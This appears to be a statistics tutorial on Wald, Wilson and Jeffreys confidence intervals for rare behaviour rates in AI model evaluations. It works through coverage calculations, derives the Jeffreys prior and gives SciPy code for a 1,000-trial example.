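# Jeffreys confidence intervals for behaviour rates in AI evaluations with about a thousand trials per condition

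## Behaviour rates, trials and what a 95% interval means

A behavioural evaluation is a test in which researchers run an AI model many times in one fixed set-up and count how often it does a certain thing. The result is a rate, such as the model breaking its instruction in 2% of runs. A second batch of runs would give a slightly different rate, so researchers usually report a range beside the number, called a 95% confidence interval. The textbook method for computing this range, the Wald interval, fails when the rate is close to 0% or 100%, so some researchers report a Wilson interval and others a Jeffreys interval, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys. All three methods start from the same model of how the data arise, and statisticians judge them by the same standard.

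### From behaviour to a count

Most behavioural evaluations record a yes or no for each run, such as whether the model refused the request, obeyed the instruction or made a false claim. Sometimes a single fact makes the answer obvious. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave models the job of a company purchasing assistant, put an environmental rule in their instructions, and counted a run as compliant if the model recommended a supplier with the right certificate.

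For other behaviours, researchers have to decide for themselves what counts. Lee (2026), in *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, studied assistants that claim to take real-world actions they cannot take, such as phoning the police from a chat window. Lee's coding rule counts "I'll call the police" and also the offer "do you want me to call the staff?", since the model cannot call anyone. It does not count telling the user to call the staff. A reader who used a different rule would get different rates from the same transcripts.

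Scoring can also go wrong. An automated classifier in Lee's study reached only about 70% to 95% agreement, depending on the model, so the researchers re-coded everything by hand. Scoring errors matter a great deal for rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in 0.3% of runs, a scorer who wrongly flags 1% of the runs without it will produce about three times as many false cases as real ones. A confidence interval doesn't account for these errors, because it reflects only chance variation in the runs.

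A *trial* is one run of the model, scored yes or no for whether the behaviour occurred. A *condition* is the combination of model, prompt and settings used for a set of trials. An *event* is a trial scored yes, which statistics texts call a "success" even when the behaviour is bad. The *observed rate* is the number of events x divided by the number of trials n.

The following example and its numbers are invented. An evaluator tells a model to keep every reply under 100 words and counts a longer reply as an event. Four conditions differ only in the wording of the user's message, and each has 1,000 trials.

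| Condition | Trials | Events (instruction broken) | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 | 0.0% |
| B | 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% |
| C | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| D | 1,000 | 500 | 50.0% |

### The binomial model

Each observed rate is an estimate of a *true rate*, p, which is the probability that a trial in that condition produces an event. The evaluator observes x but not p, and inferring p from x requires knowing how likely each value of x is for a given p.

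Take n trials with the same p, none of which affects any other. The probability of one particular sequence with x events and n − x non-events is p multiplied by itself x times, times (1 − p) multiplied by itself n − x times. Many different sequences contain x events, and the binomial coefficient counts them. The probability of seeing exactly x events is therefore

$$P(X = x) = \binom{n}{x}\, p^{x} (1-p)^{n-x}.$$

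If the true rate is 0.3%, the formula gives a 22.4% chance of exactly 3 events in 1,000 trials, a 3.3% chance of 7 or more, and a 5.0% chance of none, which was the result in condition A.

An evaluation can break the formula's assumptions, one of which is that the evaluator sets the number of trials in advance and does not, for instance, stop at the first interesting event. Discarding trials causes a related problem. Okamoto and colleagues planned 25 runs per cell (one model in one condition) but left out runs in which the model named no supplier, so the number of runs behind each percentage ranged from 15 to 25. Their rates describe compliance only among runs with a recommendation, and they say this makes the rates an upper bound on compliance.

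Another assumption is that p stays the same from trial to trial. If a provider changes the model version partway through, the trials before and after may have different true rates. Lee queried all the models on the same date to avoid this. The trials must also be independent, meaning that once p is known, the outcome of one trial doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Starting every run in a fresh session helps, but reusing a small set of prompts can still make the trials dependent, and that problem is large enough to need separate treatment.

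Given the assumptions, the spread of the observed rate follows quickly. Score each trial 1 for an event and 0 otherwise. The variance of a single score is p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add, so the count x has variance np(1 − p), and dividing the count by n gives a rate whose standard deviation is

$$\text{true standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error at p = 50% and n = 1,000 is √(0.25/1,000) = 0.0158, or 1.58 percentage points. At p = 0.3% it is √(0.003 × 0.997/1,000) = 0.00173, or 0.17 points. The rare behaviour's error is about nine times smaller in absolute terms, but it is 58% of the rate, compared with about 3% for the behaviour at 50%. The relative error matters more to an evaluator who wants to know whether a failure happens once in 200 runs or once in 1,000.

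The word "true" is needed because the formula contains p, which the evaluator doesn't know. The Wald interval substitutes the observed rate for p, and its problems start with this substitution.

### What the 95% refers to

A 95% confidence interval is an interval from a procedure that, in repeated sampling, has a 95% probability of containing the true value, whatever that value is. This definition, given here as in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015), is generally accepted.

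Suppose the evaluator ran a fresh set of 1,000 trials for condition C ten thousand times. Each set would give its own count and interval, but the true rate would stay the same. The share of intervals that contain the true rate is the method's *coverage* at that rate. The 95% is the *nominal* level, which is the intended coverage.

The actual coverage of a nominal 95% interval can be far from 95%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations of such intervals for AI evaluations with 15 to 100 observations. On yes-or-no data, the ordinary bootstrap, which builds an interval by repeatedly resampling the data, had coverage of 82.5% on average and 16.6% in its worst setting. The Jeffreys interval averaged 95.6%, with a minimum of 89.0%.

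A method's 95% coverage describes how often its intervals contain the true rate over repeated use. It does not by itself imply a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside one particular interval. Morey and colleagues call the belief that it does the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy", and they illustrate the error with a contrived procedure for estimating an average from two observations. The procedure reports an interval containing every number if the first observation is larger than the second, and an empty interval otherwise. Half of all such intervals contain the true average, so this is a valid 50% procedure, but anyone looking at one of the intervals knows for certain whether it contains the average.

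A procedure can have 95% coverage for a behaviour rate without using the trials. For example, we could roll a twenty-sided die, report the interval from 0% to 100% on any result from 1 to 19, and report an empty interval on a 20. Whatever the true rate, 95% of these intervals contain it. But nobody should be 95% sure that a particular one does, because the full range always contains the rate and the empty interval never does. Coverage alone is therefore not enough to make an interval useful, and statisticians also want it to be short.

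The same point applies to serious methods, though less obviously. Lee's study has 136 combinations of model and condition, each with its own 95% Wilson interval. If coverage were exactly 95% throughout, we would expect about seven intervals to miss the true rate, but the table doesn't show which ones.

The mistake is common even among people who know statistics. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found misreadings of confidence intervals in every population studied, including people with long experience. Some AI evaluators are careful to avoid it. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), an evaluation of reasoning effort in AI models, states in its statistical plan that the nominal 95% describes repeated use of the procedure.

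Morey and colleagues point out that Jerzy Neyman, who laid the foundations of confidence interval theory, meant it as a rule for behaviour. If you always state that the true value is in the 95% interval, you will be right 95% of the time in the long run. On Neyman's account, the interval supports no belief about the case at hand. Morey and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to reason from the data needs a justification from outside the theory.

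In Bayesian statistics, the analyst begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible true rates before seeing the data, and combines it with the binomial formula to get a *posterior*, the distribution after seeing the data. A 95% *credible interval* is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, so the true rate lies inside it with probability 95%, given the data and the prior. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that such intervals need additional assumptions. The prior is one of these, and two analysts with different priors can get different intervals from the same 3 events in 1,000 trials.

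People call the Jeffreys interval a confidence interval because its coverage is usually close to 95%, but it is constructed as a credible interval. The everyday reading, that the true rate has a 95% probability of being in the interval, is therefore more defensible than the strict theory of confidence intervals would suggest, provided the reader accepts the prior.

### Why coverage is never exactly 95%

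With yes-or-no data, no ordinary method has 95% coverage at every true rate. The obstacle is that x takes only whole values. A thousand trials can produce 1,001 different counts, so a method has at most 1,001 different intervals to hand out. At a given true rate some of those intervals contain p and the others don't, and coverage is the total probability of the counts whose intervals do. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) writes this as a sum, here with p for the true rate:

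$$\text{coverage}(p) = \sum_{x=0}^{n} \binom{n}{x} p^{x}(1-p)^{n-x}\; \mathbb{1}\big(l(x) \le p \le u(x)\big),$$

where l(x) and u(x) are the ends of the interval for x events, and the last factor is 1 if the interval contains p and 0 if it doesn't.

A toy method shows how coverage changes with the true rate, p. It runs 10 trials and reports the observed rate plus or minus 30 percentage points, ends included. When p is 50%, every count from 2 to 8 gives an interval that contains p, and those counts have a combined probability of 97.9%. When p is 51%, the interval for 2 events no longer contains it, because that interval ends at 50%. Coverage loses the whole probability of seeing 2 events and falls to 93.9%. Coverage jumps whenever p passes an endpoint and changes smoothly between endpoints, where it can cross 95% but cannot stay there.

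If a method's intervals depend only on the count, its coverage cannot be exactly 95% at every rate. Between two neighbouring endpoints, coverage is the sum of a fixed selection of the n + 1 binomial terms. Those terms are linearly independent functions of p and add up to 1, so the sum is constant only if it includes all of them or none, which would make coverage 100% or 0%. The twenty-sided die method is an exception because its intervals also depend on a throw, though few evaluators would want to publish error bars produced that way. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) allow for the same exception in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, where they say that exact coverage is not always possible without a randomized procedure.

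Brown and colleagues computed how large the jumps are for the textbook Wald interval. With 100 trials, its coverage is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% and 91.1% at a true rate of 10.7%. Coverage drops because the interval for 6 events in 100 ends at about 10.65%, so it includes the first rate but not the second, and 6 events turn up roughly 4% of the time at true rates around there. Coverage also jumps when the number of trials changes, and more trials can lower it. At a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 trials and 90.4% with 18.

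One way to handle this is to keep coverage at 95% or more everywhere, as the Clopper–Pearson interval does, and accept that it will often be well above 95%. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) describes that interval as unnecessarily conservative. The alternative is to let coverage vary above and below 95% and try to keep the variation small.

With a thousand trials, the problem mostly disappears when the true rate is 50%. The probability is spread over many counts, and a count near the edge of the middle 95% has a probability of only about 0.4%, so coverage falls by only about 0.4 percentage points if the interval for that count excludes the true rate. When the true rate is 0.3%, most of the probability falls on a handful of counts. Zero events has a probability of 5.0%, and 7 events has a probability of 2.2%. If a method's interval for zero events stops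 short of 0.3%, its coverage at that rate falls by five percentage points.

### Rates near 0% and 100%

Many evaluations produce rates at or near 0% or 100%. Lee ran 100 sessions for each of 8 models in each of 17 conditions, 13,600 in all. More than half of the 136 resulting rates are at the extremes, with 46 at exactly 0% and 30 at exactly 100%. Okamoto and colleagues also found rates at both extremes, with 25 runs per cell. When the environmental rule was a plain command and the prompt mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied in every scored run. When the prompt added a manager's blanket permission to ignore the rule, compliance was 0% in 15 of 48 cells.

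Within a condition the prompt never changes, and a model that handles a prompt one way will often handle it the same way next time, so rates often fall near 0% or 100%. Developers also train models against the failures they know about, which lowers the rates of those failures before any outsider measures them. A model that follows an instruction 99.7% of the time breaks it 0.3% of the time, so everything about rates near 0% also applies to rates near 100%.

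Low rates are often the ones people most need to know. Even a failure rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures in a million conversations. The difference between 0.1% and 1% may determine whether a product is fit to release, while the difference between 50% and 51% seldom changes anyone's decision. Brown and colleagues give defect rates in industrial quality control as an example where small true rates are quite common.

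In a typical evaluation, Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. The model responded safely to every harmful request and refused one legitimate request (0.33%). Its predecessor, Claude Haiku 4.5, had refused no legitimate requests, and Anthropic described the difference as within the margin of error.

How delicate such a result is depends more on the number of events than on the percentage. A true rate of 0.3% means 3 expected events in 1,000 trials but 3,000 in a million, and with 3,000 events the textbook methods work well. For the purpose of choosing an interval, a condition is *near the boundary* when it has few expected events or few expected non-events, however many trials it has. Conditions A and B of the invented example are near the boundary despite having a thousand trials each. Condition D is far from it, and condition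 C, with 20 events, is in between.

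## The Wald interval and its failure near 0% and 100%

The 95% Wald interval for a rate, which introductory statistics courses teach, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. With 1,000 trials, it works well for a behaviour that occurs half the time. But for a behaviour that occurs in 0.3% of trials, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 80% of the time, and almost all the intervals that miss are too low.

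### Deriving the interval

According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws from the same distribution approximately follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), provided the draws have a finite variance. An observed rate is an average of this kind, because each trial scores 1 or 0. Write p̂ for the observed rate x/n. It is approximately normal around the true rate p, with the true standard error √(p(1 − p)/n). A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre 95% of the time, so

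$$P\left(|\hat{p}-p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\right) \approx 0.95.$$

An evaluator who has seen p̂ wants to know which values of p satisfy the inequality inside the brackets. But p appears on both sides of it, and finding those values means solving a quadratic equation. The Wald method skips the algebra and puts p̂ in place of p under the square root:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

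If p stays fixed while n grows without limit, p̂ converges to p, the substitution becomes harmless, and coverage approaches 95%. This result doesn't establish how many trials are enough for a particular p. Brown and colleagues point out that coverage falls to zero if n stays fixed while p approaches 0 or 1.

The formula gives these intervals for the invented example:

| Condition | Events in 1,000 trials | Estimated standard error | 95% Wald interval |
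|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0% to 0% |
| B | 3 | 0.17 points | −0.04% to 0.64% |
| C | 20 | 0.44 points | 1.13% to 2.87% |
| D | 500 | 1.58 points | 46.9% to 53.1% |

The limits for C and D are sensible. The interval for A has zero width, which wrongly implies that 1,000 trials are enough to prove the model never breaks the instruction. A model that breaks it once in 1,000 trials on average would still produce a count of zero in 37% of batches of 1,000. Other methods give a usable upper limit when the count is zero.

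The interval for B starts below zero, but a rate can't be negative. This happens whenever there are one, two or three events, and running more trials doesn't prevent it. Even 3 events in a million trials give a negative lower limit.

NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, tells authors in its 2026 paper checklist to be careful not to show symmetric error bars that run out of range, such as into negative error rates. It also asks them to explain how they calculated their error bars and what they assumed. The checklist doesn't recommend a particular interval, so an author could comply by cutting the interval for B off at zero and reporting 0% to 0.64%. This doesn't change the interval's coverage, because a true rate can't be negative. It also leaves a lower limit of zero for a behaviour that the evaluator has seen three times. The warning doesn't apply to condition A, whose interval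 stays within the range.

### The estimated standard error

A batch that has too few events by chance gets both a low estimate and a short Wald error bar. Suppose the true rate is 0.3% and a batch of 1,000 trials contains one event, so the observed rate is 0.1%. The standard error estimated from that batch is 0.10 percentage points, and the upper limit of the 95% Wald interval is 0.296%, just below the true rate. The true standard error is 0.17 points, and using it would raise the upper limit to 0.44%. With no events, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has zero width.

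With the true standard error, the interval would contain the true rate of 0.3% for every count from 0 to 6, and those counts have a combined binomial probability of 96.7%. The Wald interval contains it for counts from 2 to 8, which have a combined probability of 79.8%. The normal approximation is therefore tolerable here even with three expected events, and the low coverage comes from substituting the observed rate for the true rate in the standard error. The Wilson interval uses the same approximation but avoids this substitution by solving a quadratic equation for the true rate.

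The same calculation for other true rates, always with 1,000 trials, gives the following coverage:

| True rate | Expected events | Wald coverage | Whole interval too low | Whole interval too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 63.2% | 36.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.3% | 3 | 79.8% | 19.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 87.1% | 12.4% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 10 | 92.7% | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 20 | 95.0% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 500 | 94.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

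The 95.0% coverage at a true rate of 2% is partly luck. The interval for 13 events ends at 2.002%, so it contains a true rate of 2% but not 2.01%, where coverage is 92.5%.

The errors are also badly lopsided. *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard, 2021) compares 55 interval methods and counts the misses on each side separately, for a reason that also applies to safety evaluations. Someone who wants to show that a treatment is safe will argue from the upper limit for its rate of adverse events, and will assume that the true rate exceeds that limit only about 2.5% of the time. For a model with a true failure rate of 0.3%, the true rate exceeds the Wald upper limit 19.9% of the time (see the table), about eight times as often.

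Near 100%, the Wald interval errs in the opposite direction and makes a good record look better than it should. In an example where a classifier finds 88% of 30 genuine cases, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a Wald interval of 76.3% to 99.6% and a Wilson interval of 71.9% to 95.5%.

### One more trial can lower coverage

Running more trials does not always improve the Wald interval's coverage. Brown and colleagues calculated its exact coverage for a true rate of 0.5% as the number of trials increases. Coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It recovers to 94.8% at 953 trials, then drops to 85.2% at 954.

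The second drop comes entirely from batches with 2 events. At 953 trials, the interval for 2 events ends at 0.5004%, so it contains the true rate. At 954 trials, it ends at 0.4999% and misses the true rate. Exactly 2 events occur with probability 9.6%, so coverage falls by about 9.6 percentage points. The earlier drop happens the same way with batches of 1 event, which have a probability of 15.3% at 592 trials. Before that, zero was the only low count whose interval missed the true rate, and coverage rose as a count of zero became less likely.

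Coverage drops again at 1,279, 1,583 and 1,876 trials, to 87.5%, 88.9% and 89.8%. With 1,000 trials at this true rate, coverage is 87.1%, still close to the bottom of the second drop.

These trial numbers can be predicted from the expected number of events, np. When the rate is small, 1 − p̂ is almost 1, so the upper Wald limit multiplied by n is about x + 1.96√x, where x is the observed count. For counts of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, this is 2.96, 4.77, 6.39, 7.92 and 9.38. Coverage drops whenever np passes one of these values. At a true rate of 0.5%, that happens at the five trial numbers above. At a true rate of 0.05%, it happens at about ten times as many trials, and the drops are just as deep.

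So for rare behaviours, coverage depends on the expected number of events and hardly at all on n. In *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, McGrath and Burke (2021) calculated a coverage of 93.1% for about 600 trials at a true rate of 1%, and 93.4% for about 6 million trials at a true rate of one in a million. Both cases have 6 expected events. With about 600 trials, coverage falls to 45.2% at a true rate of 0.1% and to 5.8% at 0.01%. Gillibert and colleagues even found that, for a given expected number of events, the errors in coverage are somewhat larger when n is larger.

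### Textbook rules

Textbooks usually give a warning with the Wald interval, and Brown and colleagues found six versions of it in a sample of 11 popular texts. Two of them concern the number of trials: n should be "quite large", or n should be at least 50 unless p is very small. The results for a true rate of 0.5% show that a large n is not enough. The second version leaves "very small" undefined, and even at a true rate of 20%, coverage with 98 trials is only 92.8%.

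The best-known rule requires at least 5 expected events and 5 expected non-events, or 10 of each in stricter books. It uses the right quantity, but an evaluator can't check it without knowing p, and the thresholds are too low. Brown and colleagues proved that, as n grows without limit, the worst coverage among true rates that satisfy the rule is at most 87.5% for a threshold of 5, 91.3% for 7 and 92.6% for 10. The same paper gives the worst cases themselves as 87.0% for a threshold of 5 and 90.5% for 10. The drop to 87.5% coverage at 1,279 trials, for example, occurs with 6.4 expected events, which satisfies the usual threshold of 5. Another version of the rule requires np(1 − p) to be at least 5 or 10, which is nearly the same condition when p is small.

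Other textbooks give rules that an evaluator can check, because they use the observed rate in place of the unknown p. Some require at least 5 or 10 observed events and the same minimum number of non-events. Others require that the observed rate plus or minus three estimated standard errors not reach 0 or 1. Brown and colleagues call these rules useless, because coverage is an average over all the data sets that could have occurred, and a rule about the one that did occur can't guarantee it. That is a little harsh, since an evaluator following either rule would rightly avoid the Wald interval in conditions A and B. But someone who uses the Wald interval only when there are at least 5 events must report something else for 0 to 4 events, and the coverage of the whole procedure depends on what that is.

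Gillibert and colleagues would raise the rule's threshold to more than 40 observed events and more than 40 non-events. They found that even then, the error on one side can be 3.75% instead of 2.5%. Condition C, with 20 events, fails this test, and only condition D passes.

McGrath and Burke are less critical of the Wald interval. They argue that an interval is useful only if its half-width is reasonably small compared with the rate, and they suggest a limit of half the rate. That takes about 16 expected events, at which point the Wald interval performs much like the alternatives. On this view, its worst failures occur when there is too little data for any method to give a useful answer. They still find the Wilson interval better overall. At a true rate of 1%, the Wald interval needs about 8,000 trials before its coverage stays within one percentage point of 95% and its half-width within half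 the rate, while the Wilson interval needs about 2,600.

The argument is reasonable for someone planning a study who can run as many trials as the rate requires, but it is less helpful to an evaluator who has already run 1,000 trials and seen 3 events. The half-width in condition B is larger than the observed rate, so by the argument's standard the estimate is unacceptably imprecise. But 3 events in 1,000 trials are good evidence that the true rate is below 2%, and a release decision may require nothing more. The evaluator still needs an upper limit with the nominal coverage.

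Besides having poor coverage, the Wald interval is on average longer than the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, except when the true rate is near 0 or 1, as Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) found in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*. Near 0 and 1 the Wald interval is shorter, but too short to contain the true rate as often as its nominal confidence level requires.

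### The dispute over language-model evaluations

Many language-model evaluations had reported no error bars when Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended computing standard errors from the central limit theorem and reporting them beside the scores. His 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for yes-or-no scores is the Wald interval. He recommends a different standard error when questions come in related groups. He justifies this approach by arguing that the theorem applies to any evaluation with a large number of questions and scores of finite variance.

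He seems to have had in mind cases like his examples, in which two fictional models score between 63% and 91.5% on benchmarks of 164 to 9,622 questions. Even on the smallest benchmark, each model gets at least 20 answers wrong. The Wald interval does reasonably well under those conditions.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many newer benchmarks are far smaller because expert questions are expensive to write. They tested the methods on simulated evaluations whose true rates they knew. In their basic experiment, they drew 100 true rates evenly from 0% to 100% and generated 200 data sets each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for every rate. They repeated this five times with different random seeds. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the central limit theorem (CLT) contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and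 a Bayesian interval that treats all true rates as equally likely beforehand came close to the intended coverage even with very few questions.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the central limit theorem works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and Miller asks for a large number of questions. They disagree about how large that number must be and whether there is any reason to risk relying on the theorem. Bowyer and colleagues argue that the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse when n is large, which is hard to dispute for a single rate.

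A few hundred datapoints are too few for rare behaviours, though a reader could easily conclude otherwise from the full title of their paper, which warns against the theorem "with fewer than a few hundred datapoints". The simulation doesn't show that a few hundred are enough. Its true rates were spread evenly, so only about 2% of them were within one percentage point of 0% or 100%, and the 92.5% mostly describes behaviours that are neither rare nor nearly universal. With 1,000 trials, the same design would give an average coverage above 94%, but coverage at a true rate of 0.3% would still be 79.8%.

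With 300 trials, coverage at that rate is 59%. Anthropic's test of Claude Haiku 5.5 on legitimate election requests was about this size. The model refused one request in 300, for which the Wald interval would run from −0.32% to 0.99%.

Bowyer and colleagues say they worded their title to avoid implying a fixed sample size above which the theorem is always reliable, since that number depends so much on the context. For a single rate, the theorem's reliability depends mostly on the expected number of events or non-events, whichever is smaller. If an evaluator wants about 40, in line with the rule from Gillibert and colleagues, 200 trials are enough for a behaviour with a true rate of 20%, but a behaviour with a true rate of 0.3% needs more than 13,000.

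Some evaluators have stopped using the Wald interval for this reason. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes the Wilson interval for the success rates of AI agents that operate computers because the Wald interval has zero width when an agent always succeeds or always fails. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models reason in games, also reports Wilson intervals because several of its rates are close to 0 or 1.

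## How the Jeffreys interval is built

The Jeffreys interval is a credible interval for the true rate p, with a prior derived from a general rule. It runs from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point of the posterior. For condition B, with 3 events in 1,000 trials, this gives about 0.08% to 0.80%. Once the analyst chooses a prior, the rest is arithmetic, so most disputes about the method are about the prior.

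### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A prior assigns a density to every rate between 0 and 1, and the area under the density curve between two rates is the prior probability that the true rate lies between them.

The data enter through the *likelihood*, which is the binomial formula with the count held at its observed value and p free to vary. Exactly 3 events in 1,000 trials have a probability of 22.4% if the true rate is 0.3%, 6.1% if it is 0.1%, and 0.7% if it is 1%. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior density of each rate by its likelihood and rescales the result so that the total area is 1:

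$$\text{posterior}(p) \;\propto\; \text{prior}(p)\times p^{x}(1-p)^{n-x}.$$

The binomial coefficient is missing because it doesn't depend on p, so it disappears in the rescaling.

The multiplication is easy if the prior is a *beta distribution*. Beta(a, b) has density proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1) for p between 0 and 1. Multiplying this by the likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + x, b + n − x). The prior therefore has the effect of adding a to the number of events and b to the number of non-events. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), has the same density at every rate and adds one to each count.

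### Deriving the Jeffreys prior

The uniform prior is the obvious choice for someone who has no idea what the rate is, and Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace both recommended it for this problem (Ghosh, *Objective Priors*, 2011). Harold Jeffreys proposed a different general rule in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems* (1946). His rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply data from the planned experiment can distinguish neighbouring values of p.

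To find the Fisher information for a rate, take the logarithm of the likelihood:

$$\log L(p) = x\log p + (n-x)\log(1-p) + \text{constant}.$$

Its second derivative describes how sharply the curve bends at p:

$$\frac{d^2 \log L}{dp^2} = -\frac{x}{p^2} - \frac{n-x}{(1-p)^2}.$$

The Fisher information is the expected value of this quantity with the sign reversed. The expected count is np, so

$$I(p) = \frac{np}{p^2} + \frac{n(1-p)}{(1-p)^2} = \frac{n}{p} + \frac{n}{1-p} = \frac{n}{p(1-p)}.$$

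This is 1 divided by the square of the true standard error. Its square root is therefore 1 divided by the standard error, and Jeffreys's rule gives

$$\text{prior}(p) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = p^{-1/2}(1-p)^{-1/2}.$$

The factor √n is the same for every p, so it drops out and the prior doesn't depend on the number of trials. The exponents are those of Beta(1/2, 1/2), and the constant that makes the area equal to 1 is 1/π.

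The density of the Jeffreys prior is U-shaped, lowest at 50% and rising without limit towards 0% and 100%, although the area under it is finite. This shape expresses ignorance by spreading probability evenly when distances between rates are measured in standard errors. With 1,000 trials, the standard error is 1.58 percentage points at a rate of 50% and 0.17 points at 0.3%. Under the Jeffreys prior, a range one standard error wide holds about 1% of the probability in both places. Under the uniform prior, the range around 50% holds about nine times as much as the one around 0.3%.

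### The same answer on every scale

An analyst can describe how often a behaviour occurs by its rate p, its odds p/(1 − p), or the logarithm of those odds (log-odds), which many statistical models use. A rule for choosing a prior should ideally lead to the same conclusions on every scale, but giving every value the same density can lead to different conclusions on different scales.

Two analysts with the same data for condition B can both choose a flat prior and get different intervals. One works with rates, starts from Beta(1, 1), and gets an interval of 0.11% to 0.87%. The other works with log-odds. A flat density on that scale corresponds to a density proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)) on the scale of rates, because a small change in a rate near 0 or 1 is a large change in log-odds. This prior is Beta(0, 0), often named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. It is *improper*, meaning that the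 area under it is infinite, but it still gives a usable posterior for condition B, with an interval of 0.06% to 0.72%.

Now let the second analyst follow Jeffreys's rule instead. Write η for the log-odds. The rate changes with η at the speed dp/dη = p(1 − p), and Fisher information changes scale by the square of that speed:

$$I(\eta) = \frac{n}{p(1-p)}\times\big(p(1-p)\big)^2 = n\,p(1-p).$$

The prior on log-odds is therefore proportional to √(p(1 − p)). To translate it back into a prior on rates, divide by dp/dη:

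$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

This is the Jeffreys prior again. The same cancellation happens for odds and for any other smooth one-to-one scale. The property is called *invariance*.

The Jeffreys prior for a rate p is uniform over φ, the angle whose sine is √p. The standard error of the estimate of φ from n trials is approximately 1/(2√n), whatever the true rate.

Invariance narrows the choice of prior but doesn't determine it, because other rules are also invariant. One that Ghosh derives gives Beta(1/4, 1/4) for a rate. Jeffreys himself didn't always use the prior named after him. According to Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, he used a flat prior on the rate when testing whether it equalled a particular value.

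### From 3 events to an interval

Updating the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior with x events in n trials gives a posterior of Beta(x + 1/2, n − x + 1/2). For condition B this is Beta(3.5, 997.5), whose density is proportional to p^2.5 (1 − p)^996.5. The lower limit of the 95% interval, 0.0846%, is the rate with 2.5% of the posterior probability below it. The upper limit, 0.798%, is the rate with 2.5% above it. An evaluator would report 3 events in 1,000 trials, an observed rate of 0.3%, and a 95% Jeffreys interval of 0.08% to 0.80%.

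The lower limit is 0.22 percentage points below the observed rate of 0.3%, and the upper limit is 0.50 points above it. These distances differ because the count varies more by chance when the true rate is higher. If the true rate were 0.8%, the standard error would be 0.28 points, and the observed rate would be about 1.8 standard errors below the true rate. If the true rate were 0.085%, the standard error would be 0.09 points, and the observed rate would be about 2.3 standard errors above it. So 3 events are easier to reconcile with a true rate 0.50 points above 0.3% than with one 0.22 points below it. The Wald interval uses the same standard error on both sides, so its limits are equally far from the observed rate.

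The limits also can't fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because a beta distribution has no probability there. One event in 1,000 trials gives a Jeffreys interval of 0.01% to 0.47%, while the Wald interval starts at −0.10%. The asymmetry fades with more events. Condition C, with 20 events, has an interval of 1.27% to 3.01%, and condition D, with 500, has an interval of 46.9% to 53.1%, the same as the Wald interval to the digits shown. Brown and colleagues replace the formula's lower limit with 0 when the count is 0, and its upper limit with 1 when the count is n.

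No simple formula gives the limits, and in 2001 this was a real obstacle. Brown and colleagues expected "psychological resistance" to the interval for this reason, and they printed a table of limits for 7 to 30 trials along with an approximation for hand calculation. Software has made both unnecessary. In SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, the function `beta.ppf` returns the rate below which a given share of a beta distribution lies:

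```python
from scipy.stats import beta
print(beta.ppf([0.025, 0.975], 3 + 0.5, 1000 - 3 + 0.5))
```

This prints the limits as proportions, about 0.00085 and 0.00798. The Python library statsmodels can also compute the interval in one call, `proportion_confint(3, 1000, method="jeffreys")`. Without the `method` argument, the function returns the Wald interval, cut off at zero. The function does not adjust the Jeffreys limits at counts of 0 and n.

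### Equal tails or highest density

Many ranges contain 95% of the posterior probability. The Jeffreys interval is usually *equal-tailed*, meaning it leaves out 2.5% of the probability on each side. A *highest-density* interval instead includes the rates with the highest posterior density until it contains 95% of the probability, which makes it the shortest such range.

For condition B, the highest-density interval is about 0.05% to 0.72%. It is about 6% shorter than the equal-tailed interval, but it leaves about 0.5% of the probability below the lower limit and 4.5% above the upper limit. That makes it a poor choice for a safety evaluation, because readers look mainly at the upper limit and will usually assume that the chance of a higher rate is 2.5%.

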